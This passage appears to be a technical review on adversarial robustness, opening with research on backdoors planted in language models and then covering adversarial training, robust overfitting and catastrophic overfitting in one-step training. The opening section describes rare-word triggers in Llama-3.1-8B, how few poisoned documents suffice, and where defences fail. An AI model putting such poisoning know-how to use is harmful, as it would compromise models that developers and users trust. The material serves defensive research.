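Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses another that causes a different behaviour. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, each with a trigger of three rare words, and removed one at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. So did removing triggers that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Training on clean text alone did not have this effect.

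Removing other kinds of backdoor left the triggers for the fixed phrases "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" almost fully effective. Since all eight triggers had the same form, the model may partly have learned to ignore groups of three rare words. The training might not work against an attacker who used a writing style as the trigger.

### A constant number of poisoned documents

Most of these experiments describe the attack by its poison rate, but the number of poisoned examples may matter more. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues which found that planting a backdoor in a language model takes nearly the same number of poisoned examples whatever the model's size. Larger models usually train on more text, so those examples are a smaller share of their data. If 500 documents were enough, for example, they would make up 1% of a collection of 50,000 but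 0.0005% of one of 100 million.

This is a problem for defences that rely on poisoned examples standing out in the statistics of the dataset. BadLLM-TG searches for the attacker's label among the 5% of examples with the most variable confidence. In a set of one million, that is 50,000 examples. Even if these included all 500 poisoned examples, only 1% would be poisoned, and a slight imbalance among the clean examples could make the defence pick the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues tested only poison rates from 10% to 40%.

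Methods that repair a finished model do not need to find the poisoned data, so a low poison rate hinders them less. But Iwahana and colleagues poisoned about 1% of their training data, and Kim and Lee poisoned 20%, so their results do not show how well the repairs work on backdoors planted at much lower rates.

A constant number of poisoned documents could even help a defender who guesses the trigger correctly. Benign Backdoor Augmentation needs enough correctly labelled examples to outweigh the false ones, and 5,000 would outnumber 500 poisoned documents ten to one in a dataset of any size.

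## What adversarial training costs in accuracy, and its decline in long runs

Several defences against triggers lowered clean accuracy, but those networks were trained on poisoned data, which could also have lowered it. In CIFAR-10 experiments without triggers, adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy, and long training runs can undo part of the protection gained earlier. Unless stated otherwise, the perturbation budget is about 8/255 per pixel value.

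### One dependable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One feature equals the class with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d features predicts the class only weakly, because it is a random number with variance 1 whose mean is η times the class, where η is small.

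Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each one alone is almost useless, but their average has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.87% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the average. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The same change only moves the dependable feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate under attack.

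The theorem covers every classifier for this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ (δ is an error rate here, not a perturbation) and the adversary can shift each feature by 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%. In 5% of untouched examples, the dependable feature disagrees with the weak ones and is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these examples wrong, so it follows the dependable feature on at most a fifth of them. The attack reverses the weak features, which creates the same disagreement in 95% of examples, but with the dependable feature now right. Because the inputs look the same in both cases, the classifier is right on at most a fifth of that 95%. In the remaining 5%, every feature points to the wrong class, and a classifier that contradicted them all would fall below 99% accuracy on untouched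 examples.

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy could reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy could reach 95%. More training data does not change these limits, because they apply even to a classifier that knows the whole distribution. Weng and colleagues later used the same distinction between features to explain the backdoor results, treating the patch as the dependable feature.

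The theorem doesn't prove that the same conflict exists for photographs, which people seem to classify both accurately and robustly. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks may still get some of their accuracy from weak features, and would lose it under adversarial training. Their experiments fit this account. With few training examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because it worked like data augmentation. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually networks trained normally did better.

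### Setting the balance with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors of an attacked classifier into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%, so its boundary error was 41.5%.

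Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where x′ is any image within the budget around x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the network if its answer changes between x and x′, whatever the right answer is, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network.

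| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, going from the lowest weight to the highest lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

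### A peak in robust accuracy, then a fall

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks get worse on test data when training continues too long. This seldom happens with ordinary networks. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy on test images. It peaked at 56.8% soon after the 100th pass through the data, when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates, and had fallen to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, so the network was overfitting to the perturbed versions of those images, which Rice and colleagues called robust overfitting.

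"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" found that robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on adversarial examples, declined in long training runs on every dataset it tested. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5% by the end of training. Larger networks were more robust overall but declined in the same way. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't prevent it.

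Monitoring clean accuracy won't reveal the decline in robustness, because clean accuracy tends to keep improving. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) reports a CIFAR-10 run in which robust accuracy fell from 48.21% at its peak to 42.46% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 82.50% to 83.99%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy was highest. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to find that point without using the test set. The network they chose this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best network of the run. The method should also work on a poisoned dataset, at least at low poison rates. If 1% of the data were poisoned, about ten of the 1,000 images would be, which could change the measured accuracy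 by only about one percentage point.

Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over ordinary PGD training came from the choice of when to stop. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, well above PGD training, but PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

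They then tried standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, each at its best setting. The "best" column shows each run at its best point, as measured on the test set. The first row's final network is the one chosen by early stopping with the held-out images.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, final | Robust accuracy, best |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
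| Penalty on squared weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

None of the remedies that used only the original data clearly beat early stopping, even when combined with it. Training on extra images did, but robust accuracy then varied widely from one pass through the data to the next, so early stopping was still necessary.

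### What the network may be forgetting

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers one explanation for the decline, based on features that several classes share, such as wheels. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a network that detects them can rule out birds and frogs even when an attack has obscured other details. But the training label for a car is 100% "car", and wheels also raise the score for "truck", so some loss remains as long as the network relies on them. Early in training, wheels reduce the loss a good deal. Later, when the loss on training images is already low, the network can reduce it further only by dropping shared features and memorising details specific to each class.

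Wei and colleagues measured how much classes share features. They calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the score of an image's own class, averaged the contributions over the attacked test images of that class, and compared the averages between classes. High similarity between two classes means that the network uses the same features for both. In a run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10, similarity rose until the 108th pass, when robust accuracy peaked, and similarity had dropped substantially by the end.

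The timing fits this explanation but doesn't show which change caused the other, since a network that memorises its training images might lose shared features as a side effect. Soft labels provide better evidence. If a second network supplies a label such as "90% car, 8% truck", wheels, which cars and trucks share, no longer conflict with the label. Training with such labels kept the similarity between classes almost unchanged from the best point to the end, and robust overfitting was mild. But soft labels could also help by making memorisation harder in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared features.

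Li and Spratling describe an earlier explanation, that robust accuracy falls because of training images whose loss has become very small. In their comparison, a method that raises the loss on those images reduced the fall from 5.75 points to 0.38. The two explanations may be compatible, because small-loss images are the ones on which a network would gain most by dropping shared features.

### The dispute over augmentation

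Cutout and mixup had failed for Rice and colleagues because each setting was either too weak to prevent overfitting or so strong that the network learned too little. Two other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues then found that augmentation worked if they also averaged the network's weights over time:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

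After every update, the averaged weights θ′ move slightly towards the current weights θ. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates. Developers test and use the averaged network, while training continues with the current one. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with 36 million parameters. The figure for CutMix without averaging is calculated from the reported score for a pair of such networks, which was 56.35%, or 3.82 points higher than for a single network.

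| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix alone was slightly worse than ordinary crops, as the earlier studies would predict, and the gain came from combining it with averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that averaging works like a vote among earlier versions of the network, which helps if the versions are equally good and make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training, and on the 10,000 test images, each of three saved versions made about 888 errors that the other two did not. With ordinary crops, the later versions had already begun to overfit, so averaging mixed in worse networks.

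Mixup improved on crops by less than one point. It worked best at settings that hardly changed the images, whereas CutMix and cutout worked best with squares 20 pixels wide. The researchers suspect that blending two images, as Mixup does, destroys the fine local detail that a robust network needs, while pasting part of one image into another, as CutMix does, keeps that detail intact within each piece.

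Li and Spratling showed that augmentation could also beat early stopping without weight averaging. They describe an augmentation by its hardness and its diversity. Hardness compares the robust accuracy of a fixed network on ordinary and augmented test images:

hardness = robust accuracy on ordinary images / robust accuracy on augmented images

If the network scores 50% on ordinary images and 40% on rotated ones, the rotation has a hardness of 1.25. Diversity is the variety of changes at a given hardness. Cutting a square from a random place in each image gives much more diversity than cutting out the same square every time, which gives little.

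More diverse augmentation generally improved both clean and robust accuracy. Their scheme, IDBH, therefore combines flips, a crop that moves the remaining piece to a random position, changes of colour or shape, and random erasing. A ResNet-18 trained with IDBH had 49.99% robust accuracy at the end of training, 1.78 points above the best result from early stopping with ordinary crops. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also found IDBH effective.

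Part of the dispute came from weak testing. Another group had used PGD attacks to measure the effect of AutoAugment, a preset mixture of image changes, and reported large gains. Li and Spratling repeated the test with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the final AutoAugment network scored 48.71%, half a point above the early-stopped baseline.

### When stronger augmentation underfits

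Li and Spratling saw roughly three phases as hardness increased. Very mild changes could raise both clean and robust accuracy. With harder changes, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy kept rising, because the network overfitted less. With still harder changes, both fell, although the gap between the best and final robust accuracy kept shrinking. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the setting is good, because a network that has learned too little also has little accuracy to lose later in training.

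The last phase starts sooner in smaller networks. In this table, the narrow network is a tenth of the usual width, and clean accuracy is measured at the point in training when robust accuracy was highest.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18: clean, best robust, final robust | Narrow network: clean, best robust, final robust |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 82.50%, 48.21%, 42.46% | 78.37%, 45.11%, 43.84% |
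| CutMix | 82.47%, 49.73%, 48.09% | 74.12%, 45.10%, 44.49% |
| AutoAugment | 83.41%, 49.15%, 48.71% | 74.59%, 42.62%, 43.28% |
| IDBH | 83.96%, 50.74%, 49.99% | 79.07%, 46.15%, 45.65% |

AutoAugment helped the ResNet-18 a little but lowered the narrow network's clean accuracy by nearly 4 points and its robust accuracy by 2.5. The best cutout square was 20 pixels wide for the ResNet-18 and 8 for the narrow network. Using CutMix with weight averaging on a ResNet-18, Rebuffi and colleagues gained almost 2 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. The somewhat larger ResNet-34 lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy, and only their Wide ResNets gained on both measures.

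*AROID* (2023), which trains a second model to choose the augmentation for each image, also warns against exceeding what a network can fit. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024), a study of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, supports the point about diversity. Of the augmentations tested individually, only changing the contrast improved robustness, and three made it clearly worse, but including those three in a larger random mixture still helped.

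### Generated images and larger networks

Image generators can supply training data when real images run out. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of Rebuffi and colleagues' work, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with CutMix and generated images, which raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 64.20%. CutMix alone added about 3 points. Generated images alone added 6.44, so combining them with CutMix gained less than one point more.

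Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went much further. They trained on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains, and reached 74% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous best. To see how far this approach could go, they also trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted the loss on attacked test images with

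L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. Better images lower E, and they also make extra data more worthwhile. With ten times the compute, the best plan is to use about 1.9 times as many images from the poorest generator but 2.7 times as many from one of the better ones.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. This is a long extrapolation from 74%, but a small human study gave a similar figure. Bartoldson and colleagues showed participants the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. A change of 8/255 per pixel value can apparently make a horse in a 32×32 picture look like something else.

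### How much of the cost is avoidable

Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from poor training. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network, a Wide ResNet, had 95.29% clean accuracy. Li and Spratling list 85.90% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy for PGD training with early stopping on the same design. IDBH, combined with weight averaging and training against small changes to the weights, raised these figures to 89.00% and 58.16% without extra data. This recovered about a third of the 9.4-point loss in clean accuracy, although the ordinary network comes from a different study. Rebuffi and colleagues' largest network, also trained without extra data, had lower clean accuracy, at 87.25%, but higher robust accuracy, at 60.07%.

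The perturbation set probably explains some of the remaining accuracy loss. An extreme example in the TRADES paper places inputs on a line and switches the correct label after every interval of length ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an adversary that can move each input by up to ε can make it wrong on every one. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error with or without the attack, so it counts as more robust, although it has learned nothing. The budget ε is too large for this task. The attacked horses suggest that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and training a network to call such images "horse" may also hurt its clean accuracy. A smaller budget, or an attack that preserved the meaning of each image, would remove this part of the loss.

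Neither change would help if photographs contain weak features like those in Tsipras's example, which are accurate on clean images but easy to reverse. The improvements so far don't rule out a smaller conflict of this kind, but they do show that a single pair of clean and robust accuracy figures is weak evidence of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy in general.

### The cost of a multi-step search

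Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. This is less than the eleven times expected from counting ten search steps and one update, probably because a search step needs no gradients for the weights. Rebuffi and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours to train their network of 36 million parameters on 32 of Google's TPU v3 cores.

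The 74% network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Matching people's robust accuracy of about 90% on these small images, which fall into ten classes, would take roughly 10³⁰ with current methods, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need more efficient methods and better attack definitions. One-step searches greatly reduce the computation needed for training, but You and Lee (2025) note in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* that these searches explore the perturbation set only coarsely and can lead to a sudden collapse of robustness.

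## One-step adversarial training that collapses

FGSM training computes two gradients per weight update, compared with eight for seven-step PGD training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used this faster method to train a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. PGD training with the same engineering speed-ups took 17 minutes to reach that accuracy, and the original PGD code took more than three days.

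The saving comes with a risk that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting is gradual, but in catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero partway through training, while accuracy on FGSM examples stays high or even rises.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using one-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. Training collapsed in the 13th pass through the data.

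| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint under PGD | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
| Final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |

A developer who checked only clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy would pick the final network, which has no protection against a ten-step attack.

### How one step misses the worst perturbation

FGSM's single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss keeps rising all the way to the edge of the budget. Suppose that the attack can change an image by a single number δ between 0 and 8, and that early in training the loss is

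L(δ) = 0.5 + 0.1δ

FGSM goes straight to δ = 8, where the loss is 1.3, the highest value available. Later in training, the loss might have bent into

L(δ) = 0.5 + 0.8δ − 0.1δ²

The slope at zero is still positive, so FGSM again goes to δ = 8, where the loss is 0.5, the same as on the unperturbed image. The loss peaks at 2.1 when δ = 4, and there the network gives the correct class a probability of only 12%, compared with 61% at either end. PGD reaches the peak in two steps of 2, but FGSM steps past it.

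The next weight update uses the image at δ = 8 and leaves the peak at δ = 4 in place. The training loss stays low because the search now finds only harmless images for the network to train on. Unlike the game θδ, this training does not spiral out of control, and the usual training log shows no sign of trouble.

Real networks show the same pattern. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network, trained with a budget of 8/255, against FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. The network had learned to resist steps of certain lengths, including ones close to the length used in training, but was weak at lengths between them.

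### Why the surface bends

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused collapse on purpose by changing the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

x̃ = x + βv(y)

The pattern v(y) is the same for all images of class y, and β sets its strength. FGSM training on unaltered CIFAR-10 does not collapse with a budget of 4/255 or 6/255. With the patterns added, it collapsed at both budgets, but only when β was close to the budget. A much weaker pattern made little difference, and a much stronger one let the network classify robustly from the pattern alone. When β is close to the budget, the pattern helps but is not enough under attack, so the network also has to use the original image.

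The researchers tested the networks on images with the wrong class's pattern to find out which information they used. In one run, with β at 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, the FGSM network used both the pattern and the photograph until it collapsed around the eighth pass. Afterwards it relied on the pattern alone, as an ordinarily trained network did from the start. A network trained with PGD kept using both the pattern and the photograph.

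Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of feature requires a more curved loss surface. Curvature rose steeply at first under both PGD and FGSM training. It then levelled off with PGD, which detects when the loss peaks partway through the perturbation budget, so that training flattens the peak. FGSM misses these peaks, and curvature ended up 100 times as high as with PGD. Once the one-step attack stops working, the network no longer has to resist perturbations and can go back to using the easy pattern.

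They tested this by removing from the photographs everything that overlapped mathematically with the patterns, so the network had no need to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any setting they tried. This is better evidence of a cause than measurements of a collapsed network, because they changed the data and saw the collapse appear and disappear.

The same thing may happen with ordinary photographs, but this is less certain. Curvature rose in the same way on unaltered CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and filtering out the finest detail in the images prevented the collapse, raising robust accuracy from zero to 47.0%. The same filter did not help at 16/255, so fine detail can only be part of the explanation.

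### Collapse as an accidental backdoor

Zhao and colleagues propose that a collapsed network has learned the training perturbations as triggers. This is plausible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A network that learned to infer the label from the perturbation could classify FGSM examples correctly without becoming robust.

They compare collapse with ordinary backdoors and with "unlearnable" data, in which someone adds small perturbations to every training image so that networks trained on the images fail on normal ones.

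| | Backdoored data | Unlearnable data | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pattern | Attacker adds it to some images | Someone adds it to every image | Training computes it anew at each update |
| Answer when the pattern is present | Attacker's class | Correct class | Correct class |
| Clean accuracy | High | Low | Moderate to high |

Zhao and colleagues regard collapse as a weak form of unlearnable data. When they weakened the perturbations in unlearnable data, accuracy on clean images rose towards normal, which would explain why a collapsed network still recognises them.

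Their first piece of evidence for separate pathways is that the perturbation directions differed between classes in a stable network, but their distributions overlapped completely in the collapsed one. They infer that one route through the network now dominates the gradient while another still recognises the image. But noisy gradients would produce the same overlap. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations lined up with their planted patterns before the collapse and pointed in meaningless directions afterwards, although the network relied on those patterns more than ever. Neither observation identifies a set of weights that forms a second route.

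Overlapping distributions also sit awkwardly with the second claim, that the perturbations contain a pattern specific to each class. To test for such patterns, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

−α‖δ_sign − δ_mom‖

δ_sign is the perturbation direction for an image, and δ_mom is a running average for its class. The penalty rewards perturbations that differ from the class average. Training then stayed stable, and final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.99% instead of zero. They take this as confirmation that the class patterns exist. However, several penalties that have nothing to do with class patterns also prevent collapse. The formula is puzzling too, since a sign does not change when the weights change slightly. As written, the penalty would almost never give the weights a gradient, so the code presumably uses an approximation.

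Test accuracy gives little support to the idea that the FGSM perturbation acts as a trigger for the correct class. Such a trigger should make images easier to classify, but the perturbation lowered the collapsed CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 80.80% to 76.62%. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 39.40% to 47.41%, but the random noise that precedes the FGSM step raised it more, to 52.36%, and random noise contains no information about the class. The network may have classified noisy images better because it was trained on them.

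A direct test would take the class pattern from images of birds, add it to images of trucks, and check whether the network classifies them as birds. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work both extracting the patterns and finding out whether the extracted patterns could cause a collapse. Until someone runs such a test, the comparison with backdoors is mostly an analogy, though it has suggested some useful remedies.

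### Weights that drift

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examines the weights rather than the perturbations. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and saved the network many times per epoch. The collapse took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With a running average of the weights, like the one that made CutMix effective against robust overfitting, robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

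Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

For checkpoints taken after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value between α = 0 and α = 1, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Because the loss is almost flat in this direction, its gradient doesn't pull the weights back. Pan describes the collapse as a sideways drift caused by the randomness of training, which averaging over many updates would largely cancel out.

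This explains why a collapse persists through further training better than it explains why the collapse begins. According to Pan, the drift in plain FGSM training is partly random but also has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. The easy features described by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are one possible cause of that bias.

The two 2026 papers seem to disagree about where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks have some weights far from their layer's average, and suspect the outliers form the separate pathway. Pan found that the damage was widespread. Restoring the 20% of weight blocks that had changed most raised robust accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The findings could both be true if every block contains a few extreme weights, and the papers also used different budgets. But Pan's result makes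 a compact, removable pathway less likely.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to start the FGSM step from a random point within the budget. Wong and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
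| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

They describe the result as equal to PGD training, but PGD with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%. They also suggested that plain FGSM fails because it always changes each value by the full budget, so training never includes smaller changes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues cite a later experiment that rules this out, in which PGD training restricted to full-budget changes did not collapse.

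Random starts stop working at larger budgets, as shown by the run that collapsed at 16/255 despite using them. Gradient alignment (GradAlign) penalises differences between the network's gradient at an image and its gradient at a nearby random point, which keeps the loss closer to linear. At 8/255, it reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack in the benchmark results Pan reports. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues saw it collapse in all three runs. Stronger regularisation might have helped, as it did on the patterned data of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues.

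The next table gives final results from Zhao and colleagues for a ResNet-18 at 16/255.

| Remedy | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start alone | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient alignment | 70.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clean fine-tuning, whole network | 73.79% | 34.35% | 15.11% |
| Clean fine-tuning, first layers only | 78.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on outlying weights | 74.84% | 36.21% | 15.70% |
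| NuAT | 75.29% | 34.85% | 18.06% |

Clean fine-tuning is a technique borrowed from backdoor removal. After a collapse, the developer trains for one pass on unperturbed images and then resumes adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues warn that the benefit is short-lived because collapse tends to recur. They still list all three runs with whole-network fine-tuning as stable, perhaps because they repeated the repair whenever it was needed.

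For a lasting remedy, they penalise outlying weights. If w̄ₗ is the average absolute weight in a layer, each weight w in that layer adds

exp( |w − w̄ₗ| / (w̄ₗ + 0.00001) − 10 ) · |w − w̄ₗ|

to the loss. With an average of 0.01, the exponential factor is about 0.0025 for a weight of 0.05 but about 8,000 for a weight of 0.2, so the penalty ignores ordinary weights and strongly restrains extreme ones. It prevented collapse in all three runs. However, the older method NuAT, which limits how the outputs for a whole batch shift under perturbation, did better against AutoAttack at similar clean accuracy. AutoAttack also more than halved the robust accuracy that PGD had suggested for the penalty, so avoiding a collapse to zero still leaves the network weak at this budget.

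SORA instead shortens the step when the loss bends. In the earlier example, the slope was 0.8 at the start of the step and −0.8 at the end. A quadratic curve with those slopes peaks halfway, at 4. For a whole image, the formula is

α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁)

where g and g′ are the gradients before and after a step of size α, and p contains the signs of g. Training computes the first gradient for the attack and nearly all of the second for the weight update, so the estimate costs almost nothing. In practice, Teymourian and colleagues replace α in the numerator with a fixed constant, average the ratio over recent batches and cap the step at twice the budget. They then choose the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α*.

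On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step size almost throughout, so the adjustment had little effect. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures, where removing it cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy on PathMNIST, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the step. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA led N-FGSM by only three points.

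Pan replaces the weights with their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. He combined this rule with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, but none did with it, and average accuracy with the rule was 50.45% under AutoAttack. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took about twice as long. Pan calculates that four successful runs are still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The rule failed with plain FGSM training because the running average drifted as well.

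### Detecting a collapse and reducing the risk

The most direct check for collapse is to run a ten-step PGD attack regularly on a small set of images. Wong and colleagues used one batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy dropped, which let them keep a network with 38.86% robust accuracy from a run that would have ended at zero. In Pan's healthy runs, held-out accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad pass of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points. In one run, raising the threshold for a reset from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one pass, and the network ended at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack.

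Weak attacks can hide a collapse in robustness. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step PGD attack while it collapsed under the ten-step attack. On ImageNet-100 with planted patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that their PGD attack failed to find harmful perturbations after a collapse, and only AutoAttack revealed the problem. One of Pan's failed networks had 59.2% accuracy under PGD on the held-out images but only 25.6% under a 50-step attack on test images. Its high clean accuracy might have revealed the failure, since it was 92.6% and healthy runs had about 80%.

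Gradients can give an earlier warning. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine between the gradients before and after the step, which is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan compared the direction of the training attack with that of a PGD attack and saw the cosine fall from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Checking only once per pass through the training data would usually miss these drops.

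Collapse is more likely with larger budgets, and with steps that start at the original image or always end at the edge of the budget. According to Wong and colleagues, some learning-rate schedules and training lengths also raise the risk. Their fast runs lasted at most a few dozen passes over the training data, while the benchmark that Pan uses lasts 100. In that benchmark, random-start FGSM averaged 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, so a single good run is weak evidence. Collapse also depends on chance, since adding measurements to the training code altered the sequence of random numbers and changed which of Pan's runs collapsed.

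The risk of collapse also depends on the data, as the planted patterns and medical images show. The evidence on augmentation mostly concerns filtering and random noise, which lowers the risk. It doesn't establish whether crops, flips or CutMix prevent collapse.

### Data that already contain a trigger

None of these studies measures attack success on backdoored data as training collapses. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues come closest with their patterned images, but each image's pattern matched its correct label, and no attacker was trying to force a wrong answer. Their results do suggest that someone who can add faint patterns to a whole dataset could make one-step training collapse at perturbation budgets where it is normally stable.

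Zhao and colleagues tested their weight penalty on unlearnable data in which every class had its own perturbation. They combined the penalty with ordinary training, so this experiment did not involve collapse either.

| Size of the perturbation | No defence | Weight penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% | 86.95% |
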